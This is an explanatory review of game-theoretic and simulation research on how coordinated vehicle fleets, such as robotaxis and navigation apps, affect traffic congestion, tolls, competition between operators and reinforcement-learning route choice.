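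*On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* extends the argument to networks of any shape with one origin and one destination. If a fleet with a given share of traffic uses only routes that independent drivers also use, then neither that fleet nor any smaller one changes the price of anarchy. In an example with three parallel roads, the fleet needs about a quarter of all traffic to change it. The condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on which routes are used at equilibrium.

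The paper also proves that, on parallel roads, the price of anarchy never rises as the fleet share grows. Its assumptions hold for polynomial cost functions up to the third degree, but not for the fourth-degree function that traffic engineers use. Wan's proof for a single fleet does not have this limit. In a numerical example with seven roads and four overlapping routes, the price of anarchy also fell as the fleet share grew, but nobody has proved this for all networks with one origin and one destination.

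A fleet below its threshold gains nothing by coordinating, because its cars' average travel time is the same as if each took its own fastest route. Today's robotaxi companies have fleet shares below 1 percent, so they are probably below the threshold on most trips. If so, their effect on other people's travel time would come from how many cars they run and where, and hardly at all from coordinated routing.

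### When an operator does better by letting go

A fleet that spreads its cars over slower roads also makes the fast roads quicker for its rival. In the two-road example, if a rival controls half of all traffic, a fleet's average trip lengthens from 8.27 to 8.47 when its share grows from 20 to 40 percent.

Wan (2015), in *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, asks what an operator would do about this. Suppose two operators each control half the traffic, so that both average 8.45. (The paper prints a figure that amounts to 8.28, but its equilibrium conditions give 8.45.) One of them then splits its cars into two halves that choose routes as if they were rivals.

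Each half has fewer cars, so it gives less weight to crowding and sends more of its cars down the quicker road. The other operator responds to the crowding by moving more of its own cars to the slower road. The operator that split now averages 8.25, and its rival averages 9.17. The overall average rises from 8.45 to 8.71.

Wan proves that, on two roads, splitting up in this way benefits an operator as much as committing to its routes before its rivals choose theirs. Splitting never reduces the rivals' travel time or the total travel time. An operator can also split by letting some of its cars take their own fastest routes, which is easy for a company with a navigation app. So even a company large enough to coordinate may coordinate only part of its traffic, which reduces the gains for outsiders.

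### Three roads on which a fleet does harm

So far every driver could use every road. Cominetti and colleagues give an example in which two groups of drivers make different trips and share only one road. The first group, with 2 units of traffic, can take road 1 or road 2. The second, with 3 units, can take road 2 or road 3. Travel times are x on roads 1 and 2, and 2x on road 3.

Without fleets, the first group stays on road 1 and the second group puts 2 units on road 2 and 1 unit on road 3. The travel time on every road is then 2, so nobody can gain by switching. The total travel time is 10, which is also the system optimum.

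Now let the first group be a fleet. An extra car on road 1 adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the fleet's total time, which is the car's own travel time plus the delay to 2 units of the fleet's traffic. An extra car on road 2 adds only its own travel time of 2, because the fleet has no other cars there. The fleet therefore moves cars to road 2. A planner would not, because an extra car on road 2 also delays 2 units of other people's traffic, so an extra car on either road adds 4 to the total time of all traffic.

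As road 2 slows down, some of the second group's drivers move to road 3, where travel time rises more steeply with traffic. The fleet stops shifting cars between its two roads when its marginal cost is the same on both, with 1.45 units on road 1 and 0.55 on road 2.

| | No fleets | First group is a fleet | Both groups are fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on road 1 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Traffic on road 2 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.43 |
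| Traffic on road 3 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| First group's total time | 4.00 | 3.40 | 3.46 |
| Second group's total time | 6.00 | 7.09 | 7.02 |
| Everyone's total time | 10.00 | 10.50 | 10.48 |

The fleet saves 0.60 and the outsiders lose 1.09. If the outsiders also form a fleet, their total falls only from 7.09 to 7.02. If they alone form a fleet, nothing changes, because their marginal costs on roads 2 and 3 are already equal at the old equilibrium.

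On Pigou's roads, the fleet shares the crowded road with outsiders, so they also benefit from any relief. Here, only the fleet benefits, because only its cars use road 1, and the extra crowding falls mostly on outsiders, who make up most of the traffic on road 2. This could happen if a robotaxi company's customers fill one road, say from an airport, while a parallel road carries mainly other people's commutes.

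### A fleet that slows itself down

In a second example by Cominetti and colleagues, one unit of independent drivers and a fleet of one unit share a road that takes x. The independent drivers can instead use a road that always takes 1.9, and the fleet can instead use one that always takes 2.8.

If the fleet's cars chose for themselves, all of them would use the shared road, and independent drivers would join them until every trip took 1.9. At that point, an extra fleet car on the shared road adds 1.9 + 1 = 2.9 to the fleet's total time, slightly more than the 2.8 it would add on the fleet's own road, so the fleet starts moving cars there. But an independent driver from the other road replaces each car that leaves, so the shared road still takes 1.9. This continues until a tenth of the fleet has left and no independent drivers remain on the other road.

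The fleet now has a tenth of its cars on a road that takes 2.8 and the rest on a road that is no faster than before, so its average travel time has risen from 1.9 to 1.99. The total travel time is 3.89, against 2.9 at the system optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.34. This is slightly above 4/3, the highest possible price of anarchy for independent drivers when cost functions are straight lines.

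The operator would do better not to withdraw any cars from the road. In the model it withdraws them because each withdrawal would shorten the fleet's total time if everyone else's routes stayed fixed. An operator that watched the road refill day after day might notice the mistake, which is one reason to study repeated play as well as a single equilibrium.

### How large the loss can get

Cominetti and colleagues proved that if K fleets control all the traffic and cost functions are straight lines, the price of anarchy is at most (3K + 1)/(2K + 2). This bound is 1 for one fleet, 1.17 for two, 1.25 for three and 1.33 for five, and it approaches 1.5 as the number of fleets grows. Independent drivers count as a very large number of tiny fleets, so the bound is also 1.5 when they share the roads with fleets.

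Steeper cost functions widen the gap. The paper's limits are 2.56 for second-degree polynomials and 7.83 for third-degree ones, and its method gives no limit for the fourth degree. Tobias Harks later found tighter limits for the second degree and above. Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann then showed that these limits are exact for congestion games, the wider class that includes these routing models.

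| Degree of the cost functions | Worst case, independent drivers only | Worst case with fleets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 11.09 |

The last column gives the highest ratios that the theory alone cannot rule out, not forecasts. When Cominetti and colleagues adapted their shared-road example to fourth-degree functions, the ratio was 2.29, only a little above the worst case for independent drivers. The guarantee about a planner with twice the traffic also fails for fleets, and no larger multiple would restore it on every network.

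The fleets' effect on total travel time depends heavily on whether they serve the same trips. If they are all the same size and share one origin and one destination, their total travel time is never higher than that of independent drivers, whatever the shape of the network. If travel time on each road also rises in a straight line with traffic, the total for K fleets is at most 4K²/((K + 1)(3K − 1)) times the lowest possible. This limit is 1.07 for two fleets and 1.13 for three, and it rises towards 4/3 as the number of fleets grows. In both of the harmful examples above, the two groups travel between different places.

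### Sioux Falls and Pittsburgh

Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, found another harmful case, in which a single fleet controls 23 percent of the traffic. A few of its cars can take either a road that slows sharply as cars are added, where most of the fleet already drives, or one that slows less but is full of other people. Independent drivers would take the first road because it is much quicker, and a planner would send the cars there too. The fleet sends them to the second road to avoid slowing the rest of its cars.

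The fleet's total time falls from 168.00 to 167.95, while the total for all traffic rises from 959.63 to 959.70. If the fleet grew to include all the traffic, it would act as a planner and the total would fall back to 959.63. Total time can therefore rise and then fall as one company grows. But the rise here is less than one part in ten thousand, and the paper calls the example contrived and leaves open whether this can happen on a real network.

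It then considers the smallest fleet that can bring the whole network to the system optimum while minimising only its own total time, and the largest fleet that can be present while traffic stays at the user equilibrium. On parallel roads, the smallest such fleet must include every car unless the user equilibrium is already optimal. Networks with many trips allow smaller fleets, because the fleet can control all the cars on some trips and none on others.

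Battifarano and Qian computed these *critical fleet shares* on a simplified map of Sioux Falls with 76 road links, which is a standard test case in traffic research, and on a map of central Pittsburgh with 5,449 links. The table also gives the share that a planner would need to control directly.

| | Sioux Falls | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved at the system optimum, compared with the user equilibrium | 3.8% | 1.2% |
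| Smallest fleet found that brings the system optimum | 33% | 83% |
| Largest fleet found that leaves the user equilibrium as it is | 79% | 57% |
| Smallest share a planner must control | 14% | 31% |

The first two rows of fleet shares differ because they assume the fleet serves different trips, which the computation selected. In Sioux Falls, a fleet of 33 percent can bring about the optimum if it serves the most useful trips, while one of 79 percent can change nothing if it serves the least useful. In the first case, about 95 percent of the origin–destination pairs in Sioux Falls and 85 percent of those in Pittsburgh belong wholly to the fleet or wholly to independent drivers. In Pittsburgh the fleet is concentrated on the highways into downtown.

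No company gets its customers sorted like that. A robotaxi operator with a third of the traffic in Sioux Falls would have some cars travelling between nearly every origin and destination, and these results don't show how close to the optimum the city would come. Adding cars to a fleet of the critical size can also take the network away from the optimum again. The 33 and 83 percent shares are the smallest the solver found, so the true minimums may be somewhat lower.

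Battifarano and Qian estimate that about 55 percent of American drivers use a navigation app owned by Google, and that ride-hailing accounts for at most 14 percent of the miles driven in the largest urban areas. So only the apps come near the critical shares, and only if they started to minimise their users' average time. They argue that the apps could do this, because a driver can hardly check whether a suggested route was the quickest, and many already accept Google's lower-emission routes, which the app labels as slower.

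The small potential gain is a reason to doubt that operators would route their fleets this way. The whole difference in travel time between the user equilibrium and the system optimum is 3.8 percent in Sioux Falls and 1.2 percent in Pittsburgh, or roughly 70 and 20 seconds on a half-hour trip. To achieve a gain of that order, an operator would have to coordinate a large part of a city's traffic and send some customers on slower routes.

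### Cars that a planner controls

On Pigou's roads, a planner serving the public can reach the system optimum by controlling half of the traffic, but a self-interested fleet reaches it only with 100 percent. The planner puts its half on the wide road and leaves the narrow road to the independent drivers, who then spend half an hour on it. With 30 percent of the traffic, the planner reduces the average travel time to 0.79 hours, while a self-interested fleet of the same size reduces it to 0.87.

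The planner's cars gain nothing from this, since they still take an hour. In Sioux Falls, the 14 percent of cars under the planner's control spend 3.4 percent more time travelling than they would at the user equilibrium, while the rest save 5.8 percent. When a self-interested fleet brings about the optimum there, its own cars save 4.3 percent and the others save 3.3 percent. A city that wanted robotaxis to relieve its traffic the way the planner does would have to compensate their operators or force them to do it.

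The share of cars a planner must control depends on the network and the amount of traffic. On Braess's network with the free shortcut, the planner must control every car, because any driver left to choose will take the shortcut. In Sioux Falls, the necessary share is small in light traffic, rises as the roads fill, and falls again in very heavy traffic. The critical fleet share follows the same curve.

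### Tolls for drivers who already count some of the delay

A fleet already takes into account the delay its cars cause each other. The classic toll, x · c′(x) at the system optimum, also includes that delay, so a fleet that pays the toll counts it twice.

On Pigou's roads, when one fleet controls 80 percent of the traffic, the average trip takes 45.6 minutes without a toll. The usual toll on the narrow road, equivalent to 30 minutes and meant to reduce congestion, raises the average to 46.4 minutes, not counting the toll itself. This happens because the fleet moves so many cars off the narrow road that only 35 percent of the traffic remains there.

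Cominetti and colleagues' corrected toll for a fleet with traffic f on a road is (x − f) · c′(x), which covers only the delay to outsiders. In this example, the narrow road carries 0.5 of all traffic at the optimum, including 0.3 from the fleet, so the fleet owes 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, per car. An independent driver there owes 30 minutes. With such tolls the system optimum is always an equilibrium, but the largest company pays the least per car, which a council might find hard to explain to everyone else.

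A single toll can replace the separate ones. If everyone pays 12 minutes here, the fleet routes its vehicles efficiently, and the independent drivers stay on the narrow road as they would at the higher toll. Swamy, and Yang and Zhang, later proved that suitable tolls always exist, and Yang and Zhang's proof does not require distinguishing between kinds of vehicle. The size of the single toll depends on who controls the traffic. On Pigou's roads it is 30 minutes with only independent drivers, 21 minutes with two fleets of 40 percent, 12 minutes with one fleet of 80 percent, and zero with one fleet of 100 percent.

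A uniform toll may also fall on people who do no harm. In the three-road example with two fleets, a toll of 2 on road 2 that applies only to the first fleet restores the optimum. That fleet returns to road 1, so the city collects nothing. If the city has to charge all cars alike, the second fleet must also pay the toll on road 2, and road 3 needs the same toll to keep that fleet from crowding onto it. The second fleet, which the first fleet had harmed, then pays 2 per trip, an amount equal to the value of its travel time.

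Cominetti and colleagues also tested a cruder rule that charges every vehicle a fixed fraction of the classic toll. With straight-line cost functions, charging half of the classic toll lowers the worst case from 1.5 to 4/3, the same as for independent drivers without tolls. The authority can apply this rule without knowing anything about the fleets, but to set an exact toll it must know each operator's share of the traffic on each road and change the toll when an operator grows or two merge.

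## Models of fleets competing for customers day after day

The fleet models discussed so far cover a single day, and no customer changes operator. In a real city, the same operators compete every day, so each can respond to what its rivals did the day before, and customers can switch operators after a week of slow rides. Researchers who add these features reach opposite results. Rival operators may keep one another at the system optimum, or an operator may win customers by deliberately jamming a road.

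### A truce on Pigou's roads

*When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) models several operators that together route all the traffic on Pigou's two roads every day. At the system optimum, half the traffic takes the narrow road and the average trip lasts 45 minutes, but on any single day an operator gains by departing from this split. If three of four equal fleets split their cars evenly, the fourth does best to send all its cars down the narrow road, which cuts its customers' average trip to 37.5 minutes.

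The other operators can respond the next day. Geffner and colleagues look for strategies that meet four conditions:

- Individual rationality: no group of customers can shorten its trips in the long run by ignoring the routes its operator assigns.
- Resilience to competition: no operator can shorten its fleet's trips in the long run by routing differently.
- Optimality: whatever has happened before, traffic returns to the system optimum.
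- No collective punishment: on no day could an operator shorten every fleet's trips, including its own, by changing its routes.

The last condition rules out the simplest threat, in which operators agree to answer any breach by sending all their cars down the narrow road for five days. Everyone's trip would then take an hour, so an operator would carry out the threat only if it feared that the others would punish it for not doing so. With two operators this is absurd, because A would punish B only to avoid being punished by B for letting B off.

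Geffner and colleagues propose a milder strategy, in which every operator sends half its cars down each road and rotates them so that each customer gets the fast road every other day. If too many cars turn up on the narrow road, all the operators switch for a set number of days to the one-day equilibrium, in which each fleet minimises its own total time, and then return to the even split. Further breaches add more days. No operator acts against its own interest while it retaliates, because its routes are the best reply to the others' routes.

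### Why two equal fleets fail and four succeed

Let F be the fraction of traffic on the narrow road in the one-day equilibrium, so that the road takes F hours. A customer who ignores the operator and takes the narrow road every day spends F hours on each day of retaliation, while an obedient customer averages 3/4 of an hour under the truce. If F is below 3/4, the disobedient customer does better even during retaliation. The operators can't make the threat harsher, because an operator that sent more cars down the narrow road would lengthen every fleet's trips, including its own. The truce therefore holds if F is above 3/4 and fails if F is below it.

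With n equal fleets, F is n/(n + 1).

| Equal fleets | Narrow road in the one-day equilibrium | Does the truce hold? | Days of retaliation | Average trip on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of traffic, 30 min | No | – | – |
| 2 | 2/3, 40 min | No | – | – |
| 3 | 3/4, 45 min | Yes, just | Depends on the breach | 48.8 min |
| 4 | 4/5, 48 min | Yes | 12 | 50.4 min |
| 5 | 5/6, 50 min | Yes | 8 | 51.7 min |
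| 10 | 10/11, 54.5 min | Yes | 5 | 55.0 min |

Retaliation has to last so long because it must deter customers as well as operators. A customer who takes the narrow road on a day when the operator assigned the wide one saves half an hour. With four fleets, that customer then loses only 3 minutes a day by staying on the narrow road, so retaliation must last more than ten days to cancel the gain. Two days would be enough to deter a fleet from breaking the truce, because it gains 7.5 minutes per customer by breaking it for one day and loses 5.4 on each day of retaliation.

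Three equal fleets are exactly on the boundary. During retaliation, a customer who always takes the narrow road spends 45 minutes there, the same as the average under the truce. Only the crowding they add themselves deters a group of such customers, and a small group adds little. If a breach puts an extra 1 percent of traffic on the narrow road, retaliation has to last more than 50 days to deter it.

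Fleets of different sizes can also keep the truce. It always holds if every fleet controls less than a quarter of the traffic and always fails if one controls more than half. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the other fleets' shares. Shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent give an F of 0.8, which is enough, but shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent give 0.7, which is too low. With those shares, the smallest fleet sends all its cars down the narrow road in the one-day equilibrium and its customers' trips take 42 minutes, so it prefers that equilibrium to the truce.

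### Passengers, independent drivers and false alarms

Geffner and colleagues conclude that competition is essential for reaching the optimum, but this depends on customers being able to override their routes. A single operator fails in their model because its own best routing is the even split, so it has no threat to deter a customer from overriding it and taking the half-hour road every day. But the paper's examples of operators are Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, and a robotaxi passenger doesn't choose the road. If customers have to accept their routes, a single fleet with all the traffic reaches the optimum without competition. Two equal fleets can also keep to the even split, since the one-day equilibrium costs each of them 46.7 minutes a trip instead of 45.

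Robotaxi passengers can still go back to driving their own cars, but the model contains only automated cars. Geffner and colleagues argue that human drivers always take the same routes, so their effect can be included in the roads' cost functions. On Pigou's roads, that would hide passengers' main temptation, which is to quit and drive themselves on the narrow road. Suppose independent drivers make up a fifth of the traffic and four equal fleets have the rest. The independent drivers all take the narrow road. To keep half of all traffic on the wide road, the fleets have to send most of their cars there, so their customers average nearly 49 minutes while independent drivers take 30. A customer who quits saves about 19 minutes a day. If the operators treat people who quit as ordinary drivers and do nothing, customers will keep leaving until the fleets are too small to maintain the even split.

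Operators also need to notice a breach. In the model, each operator knows every past day's traffic and every rival's routes. Real traffic varies with weather and roadworks, and an operator that mistakes a busy day for a breach starts twelve days of slower trips. Geffner and colleagues describe a milder punishment for operators that can identify the cars responsible. The operators add a little traffic to the narrow road over many days, and the offenders can make amends by taking the wide road for a while. Rivals would have to share data on individual cars to do this. Restraint by the operators shortens customers' trips, but a competition authority might still take an interest, because economists use the same pattern of restraint and temporary retaliation to explain how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

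If the threat works perfectly, nobody ever carries it out. After a mistake or a breach by a few customers, everyone who uses the narrow road is delayed. With four fleets, the average customer loses about 65 minutes over the twelve days, including customers of operators that kept the truce. A bus on the narrow road would take 48 minutes instead of 30 on each of those days. Its passengers have no part in the arrangement, and the model does not include them.

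The proof covers Pigou's roads only. Geffner and colleagues conjecture that similar thresholds exist on other networks.

### Customers who choose their operator

In a one-day game, letting customers choose their fleet makes traffic worse. Roman and Turrini (2023) show in *Fighting for Routes* that customers of smaller fleets have shorter trips, so customers move to the smallest operator until all the fleets are the same size. On Pigou's roads, equal fleets produce the longest average trip possible for that number of operators.

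In another single-day model, *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026) find that more operators can mean longer trips on a Braess network, as on Pigou's roads. Their customers cannot change platform, but they refuse a recommended route if they expect another to save them more than some tolerance. If travel times are read as hours, the average trip takes 75 minutes at the system optimum. When customers accept any route, two equal platforms come close to that, four give about 79 minutes and eight about 83. When customers tolerate a loss of at most 3 minutes, the average is about 86 minutes with any number of platforms, including one. Competition therefore adds almost nothing to the average trip when customers are impatient, because no platform can coordinate them much. Wang and Anastasopoulos do not claim that this holds on other networks.

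Competing every day could reverse the effect of choice. The pull towards equal sizes that makes the one-day outcome worst also creates the conditions for a truce, provided there are at least three operators. But the theorem shows only that operators would have no reason to leave the truce once they were in it, not how rivals who have never spoken would reach it.

### An operator that jams a road at random

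The truce depends on operators wanting short trips for their customers. But an operator that earns money for each customer cares about travel time only to the extent that it attracts customers. If retaliation slows every operator's trips and no customers leave, the operator loses no money by retaliating.

*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos in our cities* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) models one operator of connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) that wants as many customers as possible. Every car in the model can drive itself, and its owner decides whether to drive or hand the car to the operator. Each owner has a personal factor that gives the burden of a minute in the automated car relative to a minute at the wheel. An automated hour feels like 42 minutes of driving to someone with a factor of 0.7, and like 78 minutes to someone who dislikes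 automation and has a factor of 1.3.

If the operator's routes are the same every day, independent drivers learn which road is faster and take it. Nobody with a factor above 1 will then join, because the operator cannot offer anything better than the fastest road. Drivers with lower factors are easier to keep, even at the system optimum. In one example, the optimum gives travel times of 2 on one road and 2.5 on the other. Half of the drivers are indifferent to automation, and the operator always assigns them the fast road. The other half have factors of at most 0.8, so 2.5 on the slow road feels to them like 2 or less, and they have no reason to leave either. With such a population, an operator can attract every driver and still keep traffic at the system optimum.

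Drivers who dislike automation change this. Suppose two identical roads each take 1 + x hours when a fraction x of traffic uses them. Nine drivers in ten have a factor of 0.7, and the other one in ten, who are reluctant to use automation, have a factor of 1.3. Each morning the operator in effect chooses at random, with equal odds, which road gets 90 percent of the cars. That road takes 1.9 hours and the other takes 1.1. The operator always puts the reluctant drivers on the quiet road and the others on the busy one.

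| | Even split; reluctant drivers drive themselves | Random jam; everyone is a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts' trip (90%) | 1.5 h, feels like 1.05 | 1.9 h, feels like 1.33 |
| Reluctant drivers' trip (10%) | 1.5 h | 1.1 h, feels like 1.43 |
| What a lone driver would expect | 1.5 h | 1.5 h |
| Average trip | 1.5 h | 1.82 h |

No customers leave, because a driver who quits doesn't know which road the operator will jam that morning. Either road would take 1.5 hours on average, and both groups of customers feel they do better than that by staying. Yet the average trip is a fifth longer than with an even split, and nine in ten drivers are worse off than before. The operator accepted this delay to win the last tenth of the market.

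A fleet can reach this position starting with no customers. It first copies the routes that independent drivers would choose, and people who would rather not drive join. It then sends all its customers down one road, picked at random each morning. The remaining drivers split between the roads, and their trips take 1.95 hours on the fleet's road or 1.05 hours on the other. Finally, the fleet offers these drivers the quiet road every day.

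Here a road has two typical travel times, one nearly free-flowing and one badly congested, instead of the usual one with a tail of bad days. This can hurt independent drivers even when their average trip is no longer. Jamróz and colleagues assume that being a minute late is twice as bad for a driver as being a minute early. A driver who faces 1.1 or 1.9 hours with equal chance should then leave 1.9 hours ahead every day, and will arrive 48 minutes early half the time. Rare accidents don't have this effect, because the driver plans for the bad day only if it comes more than one day in three. On roads where travel time rises more and more steeply as traffic grows, the average trip also gets longer. If the two roads took 1 + x² hours, the random jam would lengthen an independent driver's expected trip from 1.25 hours to 1.41.

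An operator that wanted only to slow other people down would behave in much the same way. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) proves that on two identical roads, such an operator should send its whole fleet down one of them, picked at random. If the choice were predictable, outsiders would move to the other road, the fleet would follow them, and they would move back. A city could not tell from the routes alone whether the operator wanted customers or wanted to do harm.

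The mechanism depends on outsiders not knowing which road is jammed before they set out. Navigation apps would give them some protection by showing a jam as it forms, so that they could take the other road. The model doesn't represent time within the day, so it can't be used to estimate how much. The mechanism also requires a large fleet. On these two roads, a fleet with a share of 1 percent that sends every car the same way makes one road only 36 seconds slower than the other.

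### Two operators and two hundred drivers

When two fleets compete, a driver can escape one operator's jams by joining the other. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated 200 drivers over 300 days on two identical roads. A trip takes 10 minutes if traffic splits evenly and 25 if everyone takes the same road. Each day, every driver chooses between driving alone and joining a fleet, and the simulations include either one fleet or two. Drivers' preference factors centre on 0.7 and differ somewhat between the two fleets, so drivers have a favourite. Rides are free, and a city pays the operators from traffic taxes in proportion to their customers.

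Each operator advertises an average travel time to every driver. If customers' actual trips are slower, they believe the next offer less. The simulation compares several ways of routing the fleet:

- The cooperative algorithm splits its customers as the system optimum would and lets them take turns at random. On identical roads, the user equilibrium gives the same split.
- RFlexV picks a quiet road at random each morning. It gives the quiet road to the customers who like automation least, and makes the two roads as unequal as it can without driving customers away.
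- RFlex does the same but rations the quiet road. It calculates on what share of days each customer needs that road in order to stay, so it doesn't waste quiet trips on people who would stay anyway.

Operators that advertised much shorter trips than they could deliver won more customers. This advantage soon faded for the cooperative algorithm but lasted for RFlexV and RFlex. The later experiments therefore used only operators that exaggerated in their advertising.

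With one fleet in the market, RFlexV won more customers than the cooperative algorithm, and RFlex won more than RFlexV. With two fleets, the randomising algorithms did slightly better than the cooperative one against a cooperative rival, but had no consistent advantage against a rival that also randomised. An operator that kept the cooperative algorithm while its rival randomised lost customers, so it would have to change its algorithm. Average travel time rose and varied widely from day to day whenever a fleet randomised.

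Neither operator clearly wins this race, and it makes drivers' trips longer. It also removes the restraint the truce requires, because an operator whose earnings depend on market share cannot afford to wait for its rival to cooperate.

The operators in these simulations know every driver's attitude to automation, so they can easily decide whom to put on the jammed road. A real company would have to guess those attitudes from past choices. Jamróz and colleagues also ran a smaller test in a traffic simulator that models individual vehicles, with 150 cars on two routes with stop signs. RFlexV again won a larger share than the cooperative algorithm, so the result does not depend on the simple travel-time formula.

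### Paying operators for everyone's travel time

Because the city pays the operators in this model, it can change what it pays for. Jamróz and colleagues tried a payment with two parts:

(1 − w) · market share + w · (average trip at the system optimum / actual average trip).

When the weight w was zero, only market share counted and randomising helped. At a weight of about 0.5, the cooperative algorithm became competitive and randomising no longer helped.

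Suppose an operator's coin toss puts 150 cars on one road and 50 on the other. Trips then take 16.25 and 6.25 minutes, and the average rises from 10 minutes to 13.75. The ratio in the second part of the payoff falls from 1 to 0.73. With equal weights, the operator would have to gain 27 percentage points of market share to offset this drop. If w, the weight on the ratio, were 0.2, about 7 points would be enough.

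Operators would still compete for customers under this scheme, and the city would not need tolls. But the travel-time part of the pay is the same for every operator, so an operator that randomises also cuts the pay of a rival that doesn't. The city would have to estimate the system optimum for each day's traffic, or operators would be paid less on days when rain slowed the roads. The formula also counts only travel time, so cut-through traffic that saves time would raise an operator's pay. Today's robotaxi companies earn their money from fares, so to apply the idea to them a city would need some other payment, such as a licence fee that varies with traffic.

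### Fares, waiting cars and side streets

Two-road models leave out fares, waits for a pickup and empty travel. Other research includes these but leaves out congestion. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates an operator in Manhattan that sets its prices and decides where its empty cars go, while travellers choose between it and public transport. A fixed penalty for steep price rises cut the share of travellers facing excessive prices from 22 percent to 1 percent. Penalties for neglecting a district worked best when the fleet had spare cars, and shortages persisted at peak times. Travel times in this model come from data and do not change with the number of cars on the road, so it leaves out any delay that empty cars cause.

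Rivals also compete over where their cars wait. In *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026), riders go to the operator with the closer car, and an established company positions its fleet so that a newcomer can take as few riders as possible. Deciding whether the established company can come out ahead is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This competition rewards operators for keeping cars waiting or circling near likely passengers, and the empty travel could slow other traffic more than any choice between two roads.

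The model also leaves out local streets. If the alternative to a main road were a residential street, the same coin toss would send most of the fleet down that street on about half of mornings, and residents could not plan around it either.

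## Simulations of fleets that learn their routes

The operators in the models so far know every road's cost function and calculate their routes from it. A real operator has records of past trips instead, and might use them to learn its routes by trial and error. Researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, whose work on random jams appears in the previous section, have run a series of simulations of such learning. Their learning cars often do worse than the human drivers they replace. When the cars do better, the remaining human drivers usually lose time.

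### How a car learns a route

The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries something, receives a score called the *reward*, and adjusts its later choices. Here the reward is the car's travel time with a minus sign, so a shorter trip scores higher. A simulated day has four steps:

1. The car receives some information about traffic, such as which routes the cars that left before it have taken.
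2. It picks one of three or four prepared routes, usually the one it expects to be quickest but sometimes one at random.
3. A traffic simulator called SUMO moves every vehicle through the streets, including the queues at junctions, and returns each trip's travel time.
4. The car moves its estimate for that route part of the way towards the new time.

If the car expected a trip to take 10 minutes and it took 15, a step of one-fifth raises the estimate to 11. The simulated human drivers learn in much the same way from their own trips. The learning cars use a small neural network instead of a list of estimates, so their estimates can depend on the traffic information they received that morning.

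The random choices are necessary because a car that never tries a route can't discover that the route has become quicker. Learning cars typically choose mostly at random to begin with and do so less often over time. In one of the simulations below, 99 percent of choices are random at first, and about 13 percent still are after 1,000 days.

### Ten learners and a give-way sign

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, tested this on two routes with 22 drivers. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way where it meets the longer one. The average trip lasts 53 seconds if everyone takes the shorter route and 66 seconds if everyone takes the longer one. Both patterns are user equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by switching alone. In the slower one, a driver who switched to the shorter route would have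 to wait for the others to pass.

When traffic starts in the better pattern, a single learning car soon finds the right route, but ten learning at once mostly fail to. With five of the seven standard algorithms tested, the cars still hadn't settled after about 8,000 simulated days. Each car kept choosing its route almost at random, and the average trip for all 22 vehicles rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. The other two algorithms came close to the original pattern, but only after thousands of days. These problems appeared with as few as three to five learning cars.

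Learning is difficult because each car's trip times depend on what the other nine tried that day. A car that experiments with the longer route, which has priority, holds up the cars on the shorter one. Those cars then raise their travel-time estimates for the shorter route, although it would be quickest if everyone stayed on it. By the time a car has adjusted to the others' behaviour, they have changed it again. Human drivers who have settled on a route don't cause this problem, because their behaviour stays the same while the cars learn.

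On real streets, 8,000 days would be 22 years. Over the whole run, the average remaining human driver lost about 12 hours with the two successful algorithms and at least 33 with the others, on a trip that used to take less than a minute. Twelve hours is about a tenth of the time that driver would otherwise have spent making the trip over the run.

An operator could train its cars in a simulator first, which would delay nobody. Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator is good enough yet, because real people leave at different times, skip days and choose among far more routes. They also show that human behaviour affects the result. When the simulated drivers could respond to the disruption by trying the other route, with a probability of 10 percent, the two successful algorithms brought the system to the worse equilibrium instead of the better one, and the average trip took 70 to 72 seconds.

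The researchers designed this network to have a good and a bad equilibrium, so failure is more likely on it than on most streets. An operator could also start with the routes a navigation app would give, rather than random choices, and test small changes, which would delay other people much less. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against learning from scratch on real streets than against learning in general.

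### Scores on real street maps

The same group built a standard test for these algorithms, the Urban Routing Benchmark, or *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025). It provides 29 street networks, 28 of districts in the region around Paris and one of the German city of Ingolstadt. Each comes with a realistic set of trips for half an hour of the morning.

They published scores for three networks with between 222 and 1,035 drivers. Each driver chooses among four routes and learns for 200 days. Then 40 percent of the drivers become learning cars, which train for 6,000 days while the remaining drivers keep to their habits. Two of the algorithms, IQL and IPPO, reward each car based on its own travel time. The other two, MAPPO and QMIX, reward all the cars based on the group's average, so those cars are a fleet in the sense used here. The table gives the learning cars' average trip time in minutes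 after training, from the best of three runs.

| | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, before any learning cars | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| Random choice of route | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Route that is quickest on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |

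QMIX was the only algorithm that beat the human drivers, and it did so only in Saint-Arnoult, the smallest network, in two of three runs. In Ingolstadt, IQL and MAPPO did no better than picking routes at random. Training QMIX for 20,000 days instead of 6,000 did not improve its results.

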